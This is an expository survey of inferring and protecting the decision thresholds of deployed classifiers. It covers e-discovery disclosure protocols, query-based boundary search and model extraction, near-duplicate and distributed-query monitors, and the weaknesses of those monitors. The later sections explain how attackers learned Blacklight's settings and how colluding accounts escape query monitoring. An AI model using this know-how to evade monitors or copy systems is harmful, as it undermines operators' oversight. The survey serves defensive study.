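Letting the requesting party read every document withheld as non-responsive would expose unrelated private material, but a random sample could miss responsive documents. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, asked how few non-responsive documents a producing party can show while proving that it has produced every responsive one. Their answer relies on a trusted third party, such as the court or the company that hosts the e-mail, and on an assumption about how the documents are arranged.

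### Critical and leaked documents

The protocol treats each document as a point in a feature space. It assumes that the documents are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier puts every responsive document on one side of its boundary and every non-responsive document on the other.

A consistent classifier is a linear classifier that agrees with all the labels settled so far. A leaked document is one that at least one consistent classifier marks as responsive. The third party has to release it because it might be responsive. A critical document is a non-responsive document that a consistent classifier could mark as responsive even if all the other labels were known.

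Suppose an archive contains six documents, each with a single score. The responsive ones score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the non-responsive ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A linear classifier on these scores is just a threshold. If every label is known except that of the document at 0.6, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 both fit the known labels but classify that document differently, so it is critical. The document at 0.3 isn't critical, because any threshold that accepts it also accepts the one at 0.6, which is known to be non-responsive.

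The critical points protocol has five steps:

1. The producing party gives the third party every document and reports which ones are responsive.
2. The third party checks whether a linear classifier can separate the reported labels. If not, it sends the whole archive to the requesting party and the protocol ends.
3. Otherwise, the third party assumes that the report is true, works out the critical documents, and sends them to the requesting party along with the documents reported as responsive.
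4. The requesting party labels what it has received, and the court settles any disagreement.
5. The third party works out which documents the settled labels leak and sends those as well.

If the producing party tells the truth about the six documents, the requesting party receives the ones at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and agrees with the labels. Any threshold that fits those labels is above 0.6, so the documents at 0.1 and 0.3 stay private. The table compares this with three false reports.

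| Reported as responsive | What happens | Non-responsive documents shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 (the truth) | The requesting party also sees 0.6 and agrees with the labels | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 is now critical, so the requesting party sees it and finds it responsive. No confirmed non-responsive document remains, so everything leaks | 3 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | No threshold fits the report, so the third party sends everything | 3 |
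| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3 is now critical, so the requesting party sees both 0.3 and 0.6 | 2 |

### Why no correct protocol can show less

Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that the protocol has four properties when the documents are linearly separable. It is correct, meaning that the requesting party receives every responsive document. It is minimal, meaning that a truthful report discloses as few non-responsive documents as possible. It is efficient to compute, and the producing party's best strategy is to report truthfully. They also prove that every correct protocol must show the requesting party all the critical documents.

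To see why, suppose a protocol never shows the requesting party the document at 0.6. Now suppose a second archive is identical except that this document is responsive. The second archive's labels are also separable, so a correct protocol must handle it. But the producing party can behave exactly as it did with the first archive, and the requesting party won't notice because it never reads that document. The protocol therefore withholds a responsive document and isn't correct.

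Proving that the critical documents are enough is harder. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan show that these documents are the corners of a region containing every non-responsive document. If a linear boundary has all the corners on its non-responsive side and the responsive documents on the other, the whole region is on the non-responsive side. So once the requesting party has confirmed the corners, no consistent classifier can label any of the remaining documents responsive.

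The producing party has an incentive to report truthfully. Whatever it reports, the requesting party ends up with at least the responsive documents and the true critical documents. A truthful report leads to exactly that set, so a false one can only add documents to it.

### What the proof reveals about the threshold

The requesting party in the example has seen a responsive document at 0.7 and a non-responsive one at 0.6. If it also knows their scores, it can infer that the threshold is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.7. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan do not discuss this, but it follows from their theorem, because no correct protocol can leave out the document at 0.6. In this model, a party can't prove that its production is complete without letting the requesting party narrow down the threshold.

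The proof narrows the threshold to the same interval that a passive observer would infer from the scores and labels of all six documents. In a larger archive whose documents lie on a line, the requesting party could still learn as much as that observer from the responsive documents and only one other. Bhandari and Shan (2025) make a similar comparison in *Verifying Classification with Limited Disclosure*. Even an active learner needs more labels as the archive grows, but on a line, checking a classification that someone else supplies takes only one label.

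The same is true with many features, since the responsive and critical documents together rule out exactly the classifiers that a full set of labels would rule out. The 2022 paper uses this to extend the protocol to large archives. The two sides run the protocol on a sample, and the requesting party then trains a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest documents on either side. The third party applies this classifier to the rest of the archive. The classifier is identical to one trained on every label in the sample. For the six documents, both classifiers would have a threshold of 0.65. The requesting party doesn't need to infer the threshold because it trained the classifier itself.

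This threshold divides the documents that people call responsive from those they don't, and it may differ from the cutoff in the producing party's software. If the software had used a cutoff of 0.75, the party would have missed the document that scored 0.7, and the protocol would have exposed the omission. If a cutoff selected the right three documents, it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A requesting party that receives the documents without their scores learns only that the cutoff lies just above the non-responsive document it was shown.

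### Where the assumptions fail

Real documents may not be separable. Suppose the document at 0.3 is responsive but scored low because of its unusual wording. If the producing party labels it truthfully, no threshold fits the labels and the requesting party receives the whole archive. If the producing party labels it non-responsive, the labels are separable. The requesting party sees the document at 0.6, agrees that it is non-responsive, and never learns about the one at 0.3. The protocol certifies an incomplete production, and the producing party does better by lying. The check in the second step can't prevent this because it applies to the reported labels, while the theorem's guarantee depends on the true ones.

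Adding features makes the documents easier to separate. So do kernel methods, which allow curved boundaries by mapping the documents into a space with more dimensions. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that their results also hold for kernel methods. But easier separation tends to make more documents critical. If there are at least as many independent features as documents, a linear classifier can fit any set of labels, so it can still fit them after any one label changes. This makes every non-responsive document critical. The theorem still holds, but the smallest possible disclosure is then the whole archive.

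The protocol also needs labels that both sides can agree on. If they disagreed as often as the expert and the first-pass lawyers did in the Redgrave study, a court would not want to rule on every dispute. Bhandari and Shan treat court rulings as expensive and count any document the court finds non-responsive as a further loss of privacy.

Finally, the third party must hold every document. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan consider this less demanding than current practice, because handing over everything leaves no room for discretion, so a lawyer can't explain a missing file by saying that it seemed non-responsive. But the proof covers only what the third party receives, so it can't expose an e-mail that the company deleted or a mailbox that nobody collected. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan add that secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing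 each other their data, can often replace a trusted third party. It wouldn't reveal documents left out of the calculation either.

### When no threshold fits every document

*Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the documents are separable. Its main proofs concern documents placed on a line by a single score, where even the best threshold misclassifies *e* documents.

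In the first version of their protocol, the producing party reports every label, and the third party finds the threshold that best fits the report. It sends the requesting party all the documents above that threshold and any others reported as responsive. It then works through the rest from the highest score to the lowest, sending the i-th document with probability min(1, c/i). For a truthful report,

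c = (2 + 2e/k) × ln(1/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure and k sets how many extra errors the protocol tolerates. If this sampling turns up a hidden responsive document, the third party sends everything.

In the second version, the producing party reports only a threshold and labels the documents above it. The third party samples below the threshold in a similar way, but resets the sampling probability to 1 each time it finds a responsive document. It sends everything only if the responsive documents it finds outnumber the other documents it has passed.

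The table applies the two sets of guarantees to an invented archive with 500 responsive and 10,000 non-responsive documents, where e = 10 and δ = 0.01. The recall figures hold with at least 99 per cent probability whatever the producing party reports. The disclosure figures are upper limits on the expected number disclosed when that party reports truthfully.

| Version | Guaranteed recall | Non-responsive documents shown, at most |
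|---|---|---|
| Report every label, k = 1 | 98% | 943 |
| Report every label, k = 10 | 96.2% | 180 |
| Report a threshold | 94% | 2,577 |

With k = 10, the requesting party is certain to see the first 18 documents below the threshold. The hundredth document has an 18 per cent chance of being disclosed, and the thousandth less than 2 per cent. Doubling the number of non-responsive documents would add only about 13 documents to the limit. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 documents to rule out 20 or more misses with the same confidence.

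The protocol needs fewer documents because it concentrates on those near the threshold, so its guarantee weakens if responsive documents are scattered further below it. If the best threshold misclassified 200 documents in this archive, the guaranteed recall with k = 1 would be only 60 per cent. The requesting party has no independent way of knowing e, since its opponent supplies most of the labels. It also sees the documents on both sides of the threshold, so it can still work out roughly where the threshold is.

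Some of this disclosure is unavoidable. Dong and colleagues prove that if a protocol's recall always matches that of the best threshold, the number of non-responsive documents it discloses must, in the worst case, grow with the logarithm of the archive's size. Their proof divides the ranking into blocks, each twice the size of the one before. The responsive documents could be the top-ranked document and every document in any single block, so the protocol has to check every block. For a million documents that means about 20 checks, compared with one when the documents are separable.

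### The value of one damaging document

The tolerance for error gives the producing party some room to cheat. Dong and colleagues say the party could hide one responsive document below the best threshold for each non-responsive document above it.

To predict whether a party would do this, they assume that hiding one responsive document is worth as much to it as keeping w non-responsive documents private. With k = 1, the party's best strategy is to report truthfully on everything above the best threshold, provided that the archive has enough non-responsive documents, including more than w for every responsive one. In the invented archive, w must be below 20, so the result doesn't cover a company that would expose thousands of harmless e-mails to hide one damaging memo.

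The recall guarantee still applies to such a company, but 98 per cent recall allows it to withhold ten of 500 responsive documents, and the memo could be one of them. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that even a party covered by the result may hide responsive documents far below the threshold, where the protocol rarely checks documents.

### Tests on 723,537 documents

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on 723,537 documents from the 2009 legal track of TREC, a series of public evaluations of search technology. They simulated continuous active learning for two requests for production, with 2,154 and 8,734 responsive documents. The software selected 1,000 documents for review in each of 30 rounds. Their baseline was a review in which the requesting party sees every reviewed document.

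When the producing party reported every label, recall was the same as in the baseline and the requesting party saw up to 50 per cent fewer non-responsive documents. When it reported only a threshold, recall was at most 10 per cent lower and the requesting party saw less than a third as many non-responsive documents. Reporting only a threshold therefore disclosed less than reporting every label, although its theoretical limit is higher in the invented archive.

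Even less than a third of the non-responsive documents can amount to thousands. For the request with 2,154 responsive documents, at least 27,846 of the 30,000 documents reviewed were non-responsive. The requesting party saw about 20 per cent of these, which is more than 5,500. By comparison, the court in *Winfield* ordered a random sample of only 300. The simulations also assumed a truthful producing party, and the proofs apply to a single round of review, so nobody has shown what a dishonest party could hide over all 30 rounds.

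Disclosure can be substantial even when the documents are perfectly separable. Dong and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 features and about 20 non-responsive documents for every responsive one, then adjusted the data to make it separable. About 7 per cent of the non-responsive documents were critical, and by the 2022 theorem every correct protocol must disclose those. They therefore suspect that nobody will improve much on their 20 per cent, although they call the comparison "more suggestive than rigorous". They couldn't calculate the critical documents for the real collection, which has hundreds of thousands of features, even with an algorithm much faster than the 2022 one.

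### Wide margins and other classifiers

Bhandari and Shan extend the critical points protocol to any family of classifiers for which a computer can check whether some member fits a given set of labels. Their bounds depend on the family's Leave-One-Out dimension, k, which is the size of the largest set of documents in which, for each document, some classifier in the family labels that one responsive and the rest non-responsive. The protocol shows at most k non-responsive documents, and for some archives no protocol with perfect recall can guarantee to show fewer than k − 1. On a line, k is 2, because a single cut can isolate the document at either end. The example needed only one non-responsive document because the responsive documents had already shown which end of the line was responsive.

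For linear classifiers, the number depends on the margin γ, a scaled measure of how far the nearest documents are from the boundary. If γ is above 1/3, the requesting party sees at most

(2 + 2γ) / (3γ − 1)

non-responsive documents, however many documents or features there are. That is 6 for a margin of 0.5 and 14 for a margin of 0.4. At exactly 1/3, the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of features, and below 1/3 it grows exponentially. An archive about one business probably contains many borderline documents, so a margin above 1/3 seems unlikely in practice.

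Their procedure also handles duplicates. Suppose the archive has two copies of the e-mail at 0.6. No threshold can accept one copy and reject the other, so neither is critical under the 2022 definition if the third party treats them as separate documents. The third party would then have no non-responsive document to confirm and would have to release everything. Bhandari and Shan remove a document from consideration as soon as they find that it can't be responsive on its own. After they remove the first copy, the second becomes critical and the requesting party sees it.

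The newer protocols also reduce the penalty for mistakes. In the earlier protocols, the third party releases everything after it detects enough errors. In the newer ones, each error by the producing party leads to a limited number of further disclosures, which depends on the Leave-One-Out dimension. This is fairer to reviewers who make honest mistakes, but it also reduces the penalty for a failed attempt to hide a document.

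Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, study a related kind of proof outside litigation. They explain a prediction with a small set of training examples, chosen so that every classifier in the family that makes at most b mistakes on the set gives the same prediction. With b = 0, the documents at 0.6 and 0.7 prove that the one at 0.3 is non-responsive, if the direction of the scale is known. If one label might be wrong (b = 1), the document at 0.6 no longer suffices. To prove that the document at 0.1 is non-responsive, the producing party would have to show the documents at both 0.3 and 0.6. Allowing for a second wrong label would require a third non-responsive document.

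### Proofs that reveal no documents

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies such proofs to the training, testing and use of models. The proofs certify that a stated computation produced a result, while keeping the data and the model's parameters secret.

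The producing party could first publish a cryptographic commitment that fixes the archive, the model and the cutoff without revealing them. It could then prove that it had produced every document whose score reached the cutoff. The requesting party would see non-responsive documents only if the software had selected them, and it would learn nothing more about the cutoff from the proof itself.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, because the two proofs concern different statements. The cryptographic proof shows that the software ran as described, whereas the critical points protocol shows that no responsive document is missing. With a cutoff of 0.75, the producing party could honestly prove that its software had selected the documents at 0.8 and 0.9 and rejected the other four, but the responsive document at 0.7 would stay hidden. Somebody has to read that document to know it is responsive,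 and the requesting party has no reason to trust its opponent's reading. A cryptographic proof could still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as certifying the software's recall on a sample that both sides had already labelled.

The time and computing power these proofs require are a further obstacle for reviews that use large language models. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI systems while they run, reports that researchers have demonstrated the proofs for small models, but that none of the four vendors it examined offers them. For the largest models, generating a proof takes orders of magnitude more time and computing power than is commercially viable. A linear classifier does far less calculation per document, so a conventional TAR system would be a more realistic place to start.

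## What limits inference against deployed review systems

The seven cases range from a spammer who can test any message to a litigant who can't run any tests. The table compares them. A "probe" is any document or question that an observer submitted.

| Case | Who can submit documents | What comes back | Does the rule stay fixed? | Probes used | What the observer recovers | What stops or would stop the observer |
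|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters trained on Hotmail messages | Anyone with an account | Accept or reject | Yes, in the simulation | Median of 9,000 to 261,000 | An accepted message close to the cheapest one | No usable starting point in some runs |
| Commercial prediction services | Any customer | A label and a probability | Yes | 278 to 4,013 on the live services | A copy of the classifier | Labels without probabilities make copying much slower |
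| Language models with a bias setting | Any customer | Yes or no at a threshold the customer picks | Yes | One per document for calibration, about nine for one probability | Hidden probabilities | Removal of the setting |
| E-mail side channels (POPFile and Proofpoint) | Any sender | An image request, or a score in a bounced message | No | 10,000 against POPFile | Words that pass one user's filter, or a copy of an interim score | Blocked images, or no bounces with scores |
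| *Winfield*, a litigation review | Only the producing party | Produced documents and a sample of others | No, the software retrained in rounds | None | Signs of miscoding, but no cutoff | The judge refused to order disclosure |
| Redgrave's opioid review | Only the firm and its reviewers | Published recall and precision | Yes for aiR, no for RAL | None | Two likely cutoffs for aiR | Confidential instructions and human filtering |
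| Critical points protocol | Nobody, since a third party holds the archive | Responsive and critical documents | Yes | None | An interval that contains the threshold | Documents that no threshold can separate |

Most of these probe counts come from systems where nobody was trying to stop the probing. Lowd and Meek simulated their mailbox, Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers in their own accounts, and Plaud and colleagues ran open models. The counts show how many answers an observer needs, but an operator can refuse to give that many. A daily limit on each account would slow the spammer, who needs thousands of answers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that flagged queries are also riskier for an observer than unflagged ones, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account.

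### Recognising the same document again

An observer searching for a boundary usually submits one document many times with small changes. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector for these near-duplicates, designed mainly for images. The detector first rounds pixel values to coarse steps, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window along the image, turns the contents of each window into a hash that can't feasibly be reversed, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, from any account, the detector rejects the new query.

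A 200-word e-mail contains 196 overlapping runs of five words. Changing one word alters at most five of those runs, so the edited e-mail still shares at least 191 with the original, while two unrelated e-mails share hardly any.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually after two to eight queries, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight rejected the queries it detected. They also built a text version and tested it against three attacks on a film-review classifier. Without Blacklight, the attacks succeeded between 86 and 100 per cent of the time and took 537 to 4,642 queries on average. None succeeded with Blacklight, which typically detected them at the second query. It wrongly flagged 0.49 per cent of ordinary queries.

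A company's archive would probably produce more false alarms than film reviews do, because replies quote earlier messages, contracts share clauses, and hundreds of employees may keep the same newsletter. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) raises this objection, using security camera stills as an example. Blacklight's false-alarm rate rose to 1.74 per cent on video frames. At that rate, it would wrongly reject 174 files in a collection of 10,000.

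An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived limits on this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. In a one-dimensional version of their simplest model, each query is a number, and the detector flags any query that rounds to the same whole number as an earlier one. Ordinary queries cluster around different whole numbers. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary queries, the detector can catch at most 69 per cent of altered queries when the attacker's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and at most 39 per cent when the standard deviation is 1. Tests of Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on large image collections showed the same pattern.

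But larger changes make the answers less useful. Locating the boundary to within one word eventually requires comparing two documents that differ by one word. In one of the Blacklight tests, attackers who knew most of the detector's settings changed each image enough to avoid detection, but their searches then never reached a result. Near-duplicate detection therefore hinders precise threshold inference more than it hinders a rough survey of what the system accepts.

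Blacklight's rejections also reveal information about its own similarity threshold, because an observer who sees which queries it rejects has label-only access to that threshold. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that learn from the rejections. These succeeded 77.63 per cent of the time against Blacklight and 87.72 per cent against PIHA, but only 4.08 per cent against the researchers' own detector, which examines how the queries in a whole series are related instead of comparing them in pairs.

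Blacklight's designers also tried to work out its settings from its rejections, and failed every time once they added a secret random value to the pixels before rounding. Two years later, a different attack usually succeeded. The 4.08 per cent figure likewise comes from a detector's own designers and covers only the attacks they tried. Both sets of tests used images, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, so neither rate can be used to predict results for documents.

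### One observer with many accounts

Opening new accounts doesn't help an observer avoid Blacklight while they keep editing the same document, but it can help someone who is copying a classifier by submitting unrelated documents. Hooda and colleagues mention SEAT, a detector for this kind of copying, which forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. That is a real expense for an individual, but the campaigns that Anthropic reported used 24,000 accounts.

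*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what an operator can detect when only their queries connect the accounts. Khilar took a public log of chatbot conversations and replaced 50 of each week's users with accounts that were jointly collecting answers. The monitor searches for the group of accounts whose topics most clearly shift together, then compares it with the most coordinated groups of ordinary users in past weeks.

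On 17 weeks of data not used to design the monitor, three versions of it caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. When the colluding accounts filled half their traffic with ordinary questions, only one of the three versions still worked, catching the campaigns in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks.

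These rates are for an unusually easy setting, because the colluding accounts made up at least 14 per cent of those the monitor examined. When they made up 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably at an acceptable false-alarm rate. A campaign was also much harder to catch if it grew slowly while the monitor was still learning what normal traffic looked like.

Ordinary users also coordinate, which limits what any such monitor can do. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Suppose an innocent group whose queries look exactly like the observer's appears in a share π of weeks. Khilar proves that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the observer in at most α/π of weeks, or one week in ten if α is 1 per cent and π is 10 per cent. Such innocent coordination is probably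 common in document review, where forty lawyers working on one lawsuit may upload files about the same companies and events from forty accounts in the same month.

If the observer's queries differ even slightly from everyone else's, the operator can eventually detect them. The best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the probability of a false alarm and D measures how much a week with the observer differs statistically from a week without. For α = 1 per cent and D = 0.5, that is about nine weeks, so an observer who finishes in one week may never face the consequences.

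### A threshold drawn at random

An operator can also make each answer less informative. Suppose a system draws a new threshold for every submission, with equal probability from anywhere in a band of width 0.05 around a secret centre c. A document with score s inside the band passes with probability

p = 0.5 + (s − c) / 0.05.

An observer who knows the width of the band has a document that scores 0.70 and submits it 100 times. If it passes 62 times, the estimate of c is 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.694. The standard error of this estimate is

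0.05 × √(p(1 − p) / 100),

which is about 0.0025 when the score is near the centre. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 625 submissions, compared with ten for a binary search on a fixed threshold.

Random variation in the threshold can help an observer who has only one document, because the share of repeated submissions that pass shows how far the document's score is from the centre of the threshold's distribution. With a fixed threshold, repeated submissions add no information because the result is always the same.

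The width of the band also matters. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that when a defender adds noise to each query, the protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's changes. Similarly, a band 0.05 wide hinders someone who wants to locate its centre to within 0.001, but makes little difference to someone who only wants to locate it to within 0.05.

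The operator can make repeats useless by calculating the random offset from the document's text and a secret key. The same text always gets the same offset, so all 100 submissions get the same answer, but a document with different wording gets a new offset. A hundred different documents that all score 0.70 therefore give a hundred independent draws, and an observer can estimate the centre from the share that pass as precisely as before. This is harder for an observer who doesn't know the scores, because when an edit changes the decision, the cause could be either the edit's effect on the score or the new offset.

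Both designs treat similar people differently. If the scores of 10,000 documents are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 500 fall inside the band, and about 125 of those get a different decision than they would under a fixed threshold at the centre. Two job applications that score exactly at the centre get different decisions half the time. If the system draws a new threshold for each submission, an applicant at the centre who applies three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing at least once, which favours people who know to try again. If the offset depends on the text, an unlucky applicant will fail every time unless they reword the application.

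### Switching between two classifiers

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) analysed an operator who switches at random between whole classifiers. They start from the idea that secrecy alone offers little protection in the long run. They prove that if an operator can efficiently learn a classifier from examples, an observer can efficiently learn the same classifier from its decisions. The observer's task is easier because at least one rule of the chosen type fits the classifier's decisions perfectly, while there may be no rule of that type that fits the real world perfectly.

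Suppose the operator has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of documents, and uses the first with probability p. The best single copy that an observer can make is wrong on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of documents. If the two disagree on 8 per cent of documents and the operator uses each half the time, the copy is wrong on 4 per cent. With an 80:20 split it is wrong on 1.6 per cent.

Randomising also costs the operator some accuracy. If the classifiers have error rates of ε₁ = 6 per cent and ε₂ = 4 per cent, using each half the time gives an error rate of 5 per cent instead of the 4 per cent that the better one achieves. Let β be the weight that the operator puts on the observer's errors, and 1 − β the weight on the system's own. An even split is best if

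βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

which in this example means that β is above 0.2. If β is lower, the operator should always use the better classifier. A compromise such as 80:20 never beats both options, because each error rate changes in a straight line as the split moves from one to the other. When Vorobeychik and Li modelled actual attacks as well, the even split was best against targeted ones, while the better classifier alone was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

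In the experiments on e-mails from the energy company Enron, switching between two classifiers that used different features made the observer's copies less accurate. This effect shrank as the operator trained the classifiers on more data, because they became more alike. The theoretical limit also applies only to an observer who wants a single copy that answers yes or no. An observer who estimates how often each kind of document passes, as in the moving-threshold example, can learn about the mixture itself.

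### How quickly an estimate goes stale

An operator who retrains the classifier may change the threshold unintentionally. Suppose that nightly retraining moves the threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001, and that an observer has estimated the threshold with a standard error of 0.0025. After six days, the accumulated drift is typically about as large as the original error. After thirty days, the estimate's total standard error is about 0.006. An observer limited to five submissions a day would need twenty days to collect a hundred answers, during which the threshold would typically move by about 0.0045.

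Actual changes are harder to predict. Proofpoint updated its rules every five minutes, while one of the models that Carlini and Nasr timed seems to have changed abruptly. An observer can check for changes by resubmitting documents from near the old boundary. If all 20 documents in a random sample get the same decisions as before, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 14 per cent of documents near that boundary would now get a different decision. This check is sensitive enough to detect a new model, but not a small shift in the threshold.

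The operator's monitoring also becomes outdated. Coordination among ordinary users roughly doubled between two periods of the same chat log, by Khilar's main measure. Two versions of the monitor that had sometimes detected disguised campaigns in the first period detected none in the second.

Inference is also harder when a system combines classifiers. Suppose a system rejects an e-mail if either of two linear filters flags it, and the observer can't tell which filter caused the rejection. A search near one message may measure the weights of the first filter, while a search near another measures those of the second. Each measurement is correct only near the message where the observer made it. The accepted messages also form a convex set, which is the harder case for Nelson and colleagues' search methods. An observer who needs to know only how the system treats documents like their own may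 still succeed, because a single filter may determine the outcome for all of them.

### What the law allows

Service terms often forbid customers to reverse engineer a product, and the operator can close the account of anyone who does. But these terms bind only people who accept them. Someone who emails a company's employees, for example, has usually not agreed to any terms with the maker of the company's spam filter.

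A threshold might also be a trade secret, if it is valuable because others don't know it and the operator takes reasonable steps to protect it. Trade-secret law forbids only some ways of learning a secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from "improper means". Article 3 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is publicly available or lawfully in the observer's possession. In the second case, the permission applies only if the observer has no valid legal duty to refrain, so a contract can remove it.

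Neither text says how these rules apply to a classifier that runs on the operator's own machines and returns results over the internet. The number of queries may matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US federal appeals court held that using software to collect a vast number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Someone who sends twenty test e-mails by hand is therefore in a different legal position from someone who automates 261,000, though the ruling doesn't specify how many queries are too many.

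People affected by a decision have rights that other observers lack. If the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might.

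Such an answer describes the decision boundary near one person and needn't include the threshold. The court also ruled that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

These rights would help few of the observers in the seven cases. A rejected job applicant may qualify, but a spammer whose advertisement was blocked probably doesn't. A litigant who wants the opponent's cutoff is asking about the opponent's files rather than a decision based on their own data. The special rules may also not apply if a human reviewer really makes the decision. But the same court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

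### Secrecy and outside audit

The case for secrecy is strongest where people are actively trying to evade the system. Query limits and duplicate detectors are useless against a spammer who already has the classifier and its threshold. The Blacklight tests give some direct evidence that hidden settings help. Attackers succeeded up to 25 per cent of the time when they could work out how the detector rounded pixels, but never when a secret value hid the rounding. Vorobeychik and Li's theorem suggests that such protection is temporary, because an observer can eventually learn the rule from its decisions, but the delay is useful if the operator changes the rule first. Secrecy also protects honest users, whose mail filter is of little use if many spammers can beat it.

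The case for outside audit is strongest where the people harmed by an error can't see it. A litigant doesn't know which documents are missing, and a rejected applicant doesn't know who else the system rejected. The operator may not know either, or may have no reason to look. Outsiders also find faults that designers miss, as the later attacks on Blacklight show. Auditing without the operator's cooperation may be impossible, because monitoring can't distinguish an auditor from someone trying to copy the system. When Khilar simulated innocent users running a standard mathematics test from ten accounts, the three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in 87 to 100 per cent of weeks. An auditor who sends the same test documents from several accounts could trigger similar alarms, so a right to audit needs to include permission to query.

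The two aims conflict less than they appear to. An auditor usually wants error rates over many documents, and a spammer who sees a published recall figure learns almost nothing about how to reword an advertisement. If an audit requires the threshold, the auditor can examine it in confidence, as Judge Parker did with the City's review process in *Winfield*. This works only if the people affected trust the auditor and the auditor understands the system well enough to find its faults.

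The conflict is harder to avoid when an operator explains individual decisions. One explanation reveals little, but applicants can pool them. Suppose a linear system uses 20 numerical features, and the operator tells each applicant exactly which values would have put them on the boundary. Each explanation gives an equation in the weights and the threshold, and 20 independent equations determine the whole rule, apart from its scale. The operator could slow this down by rounding, for example by saying that an income about 200 euros higher would have changed the result, and applicants would still know what to do next.
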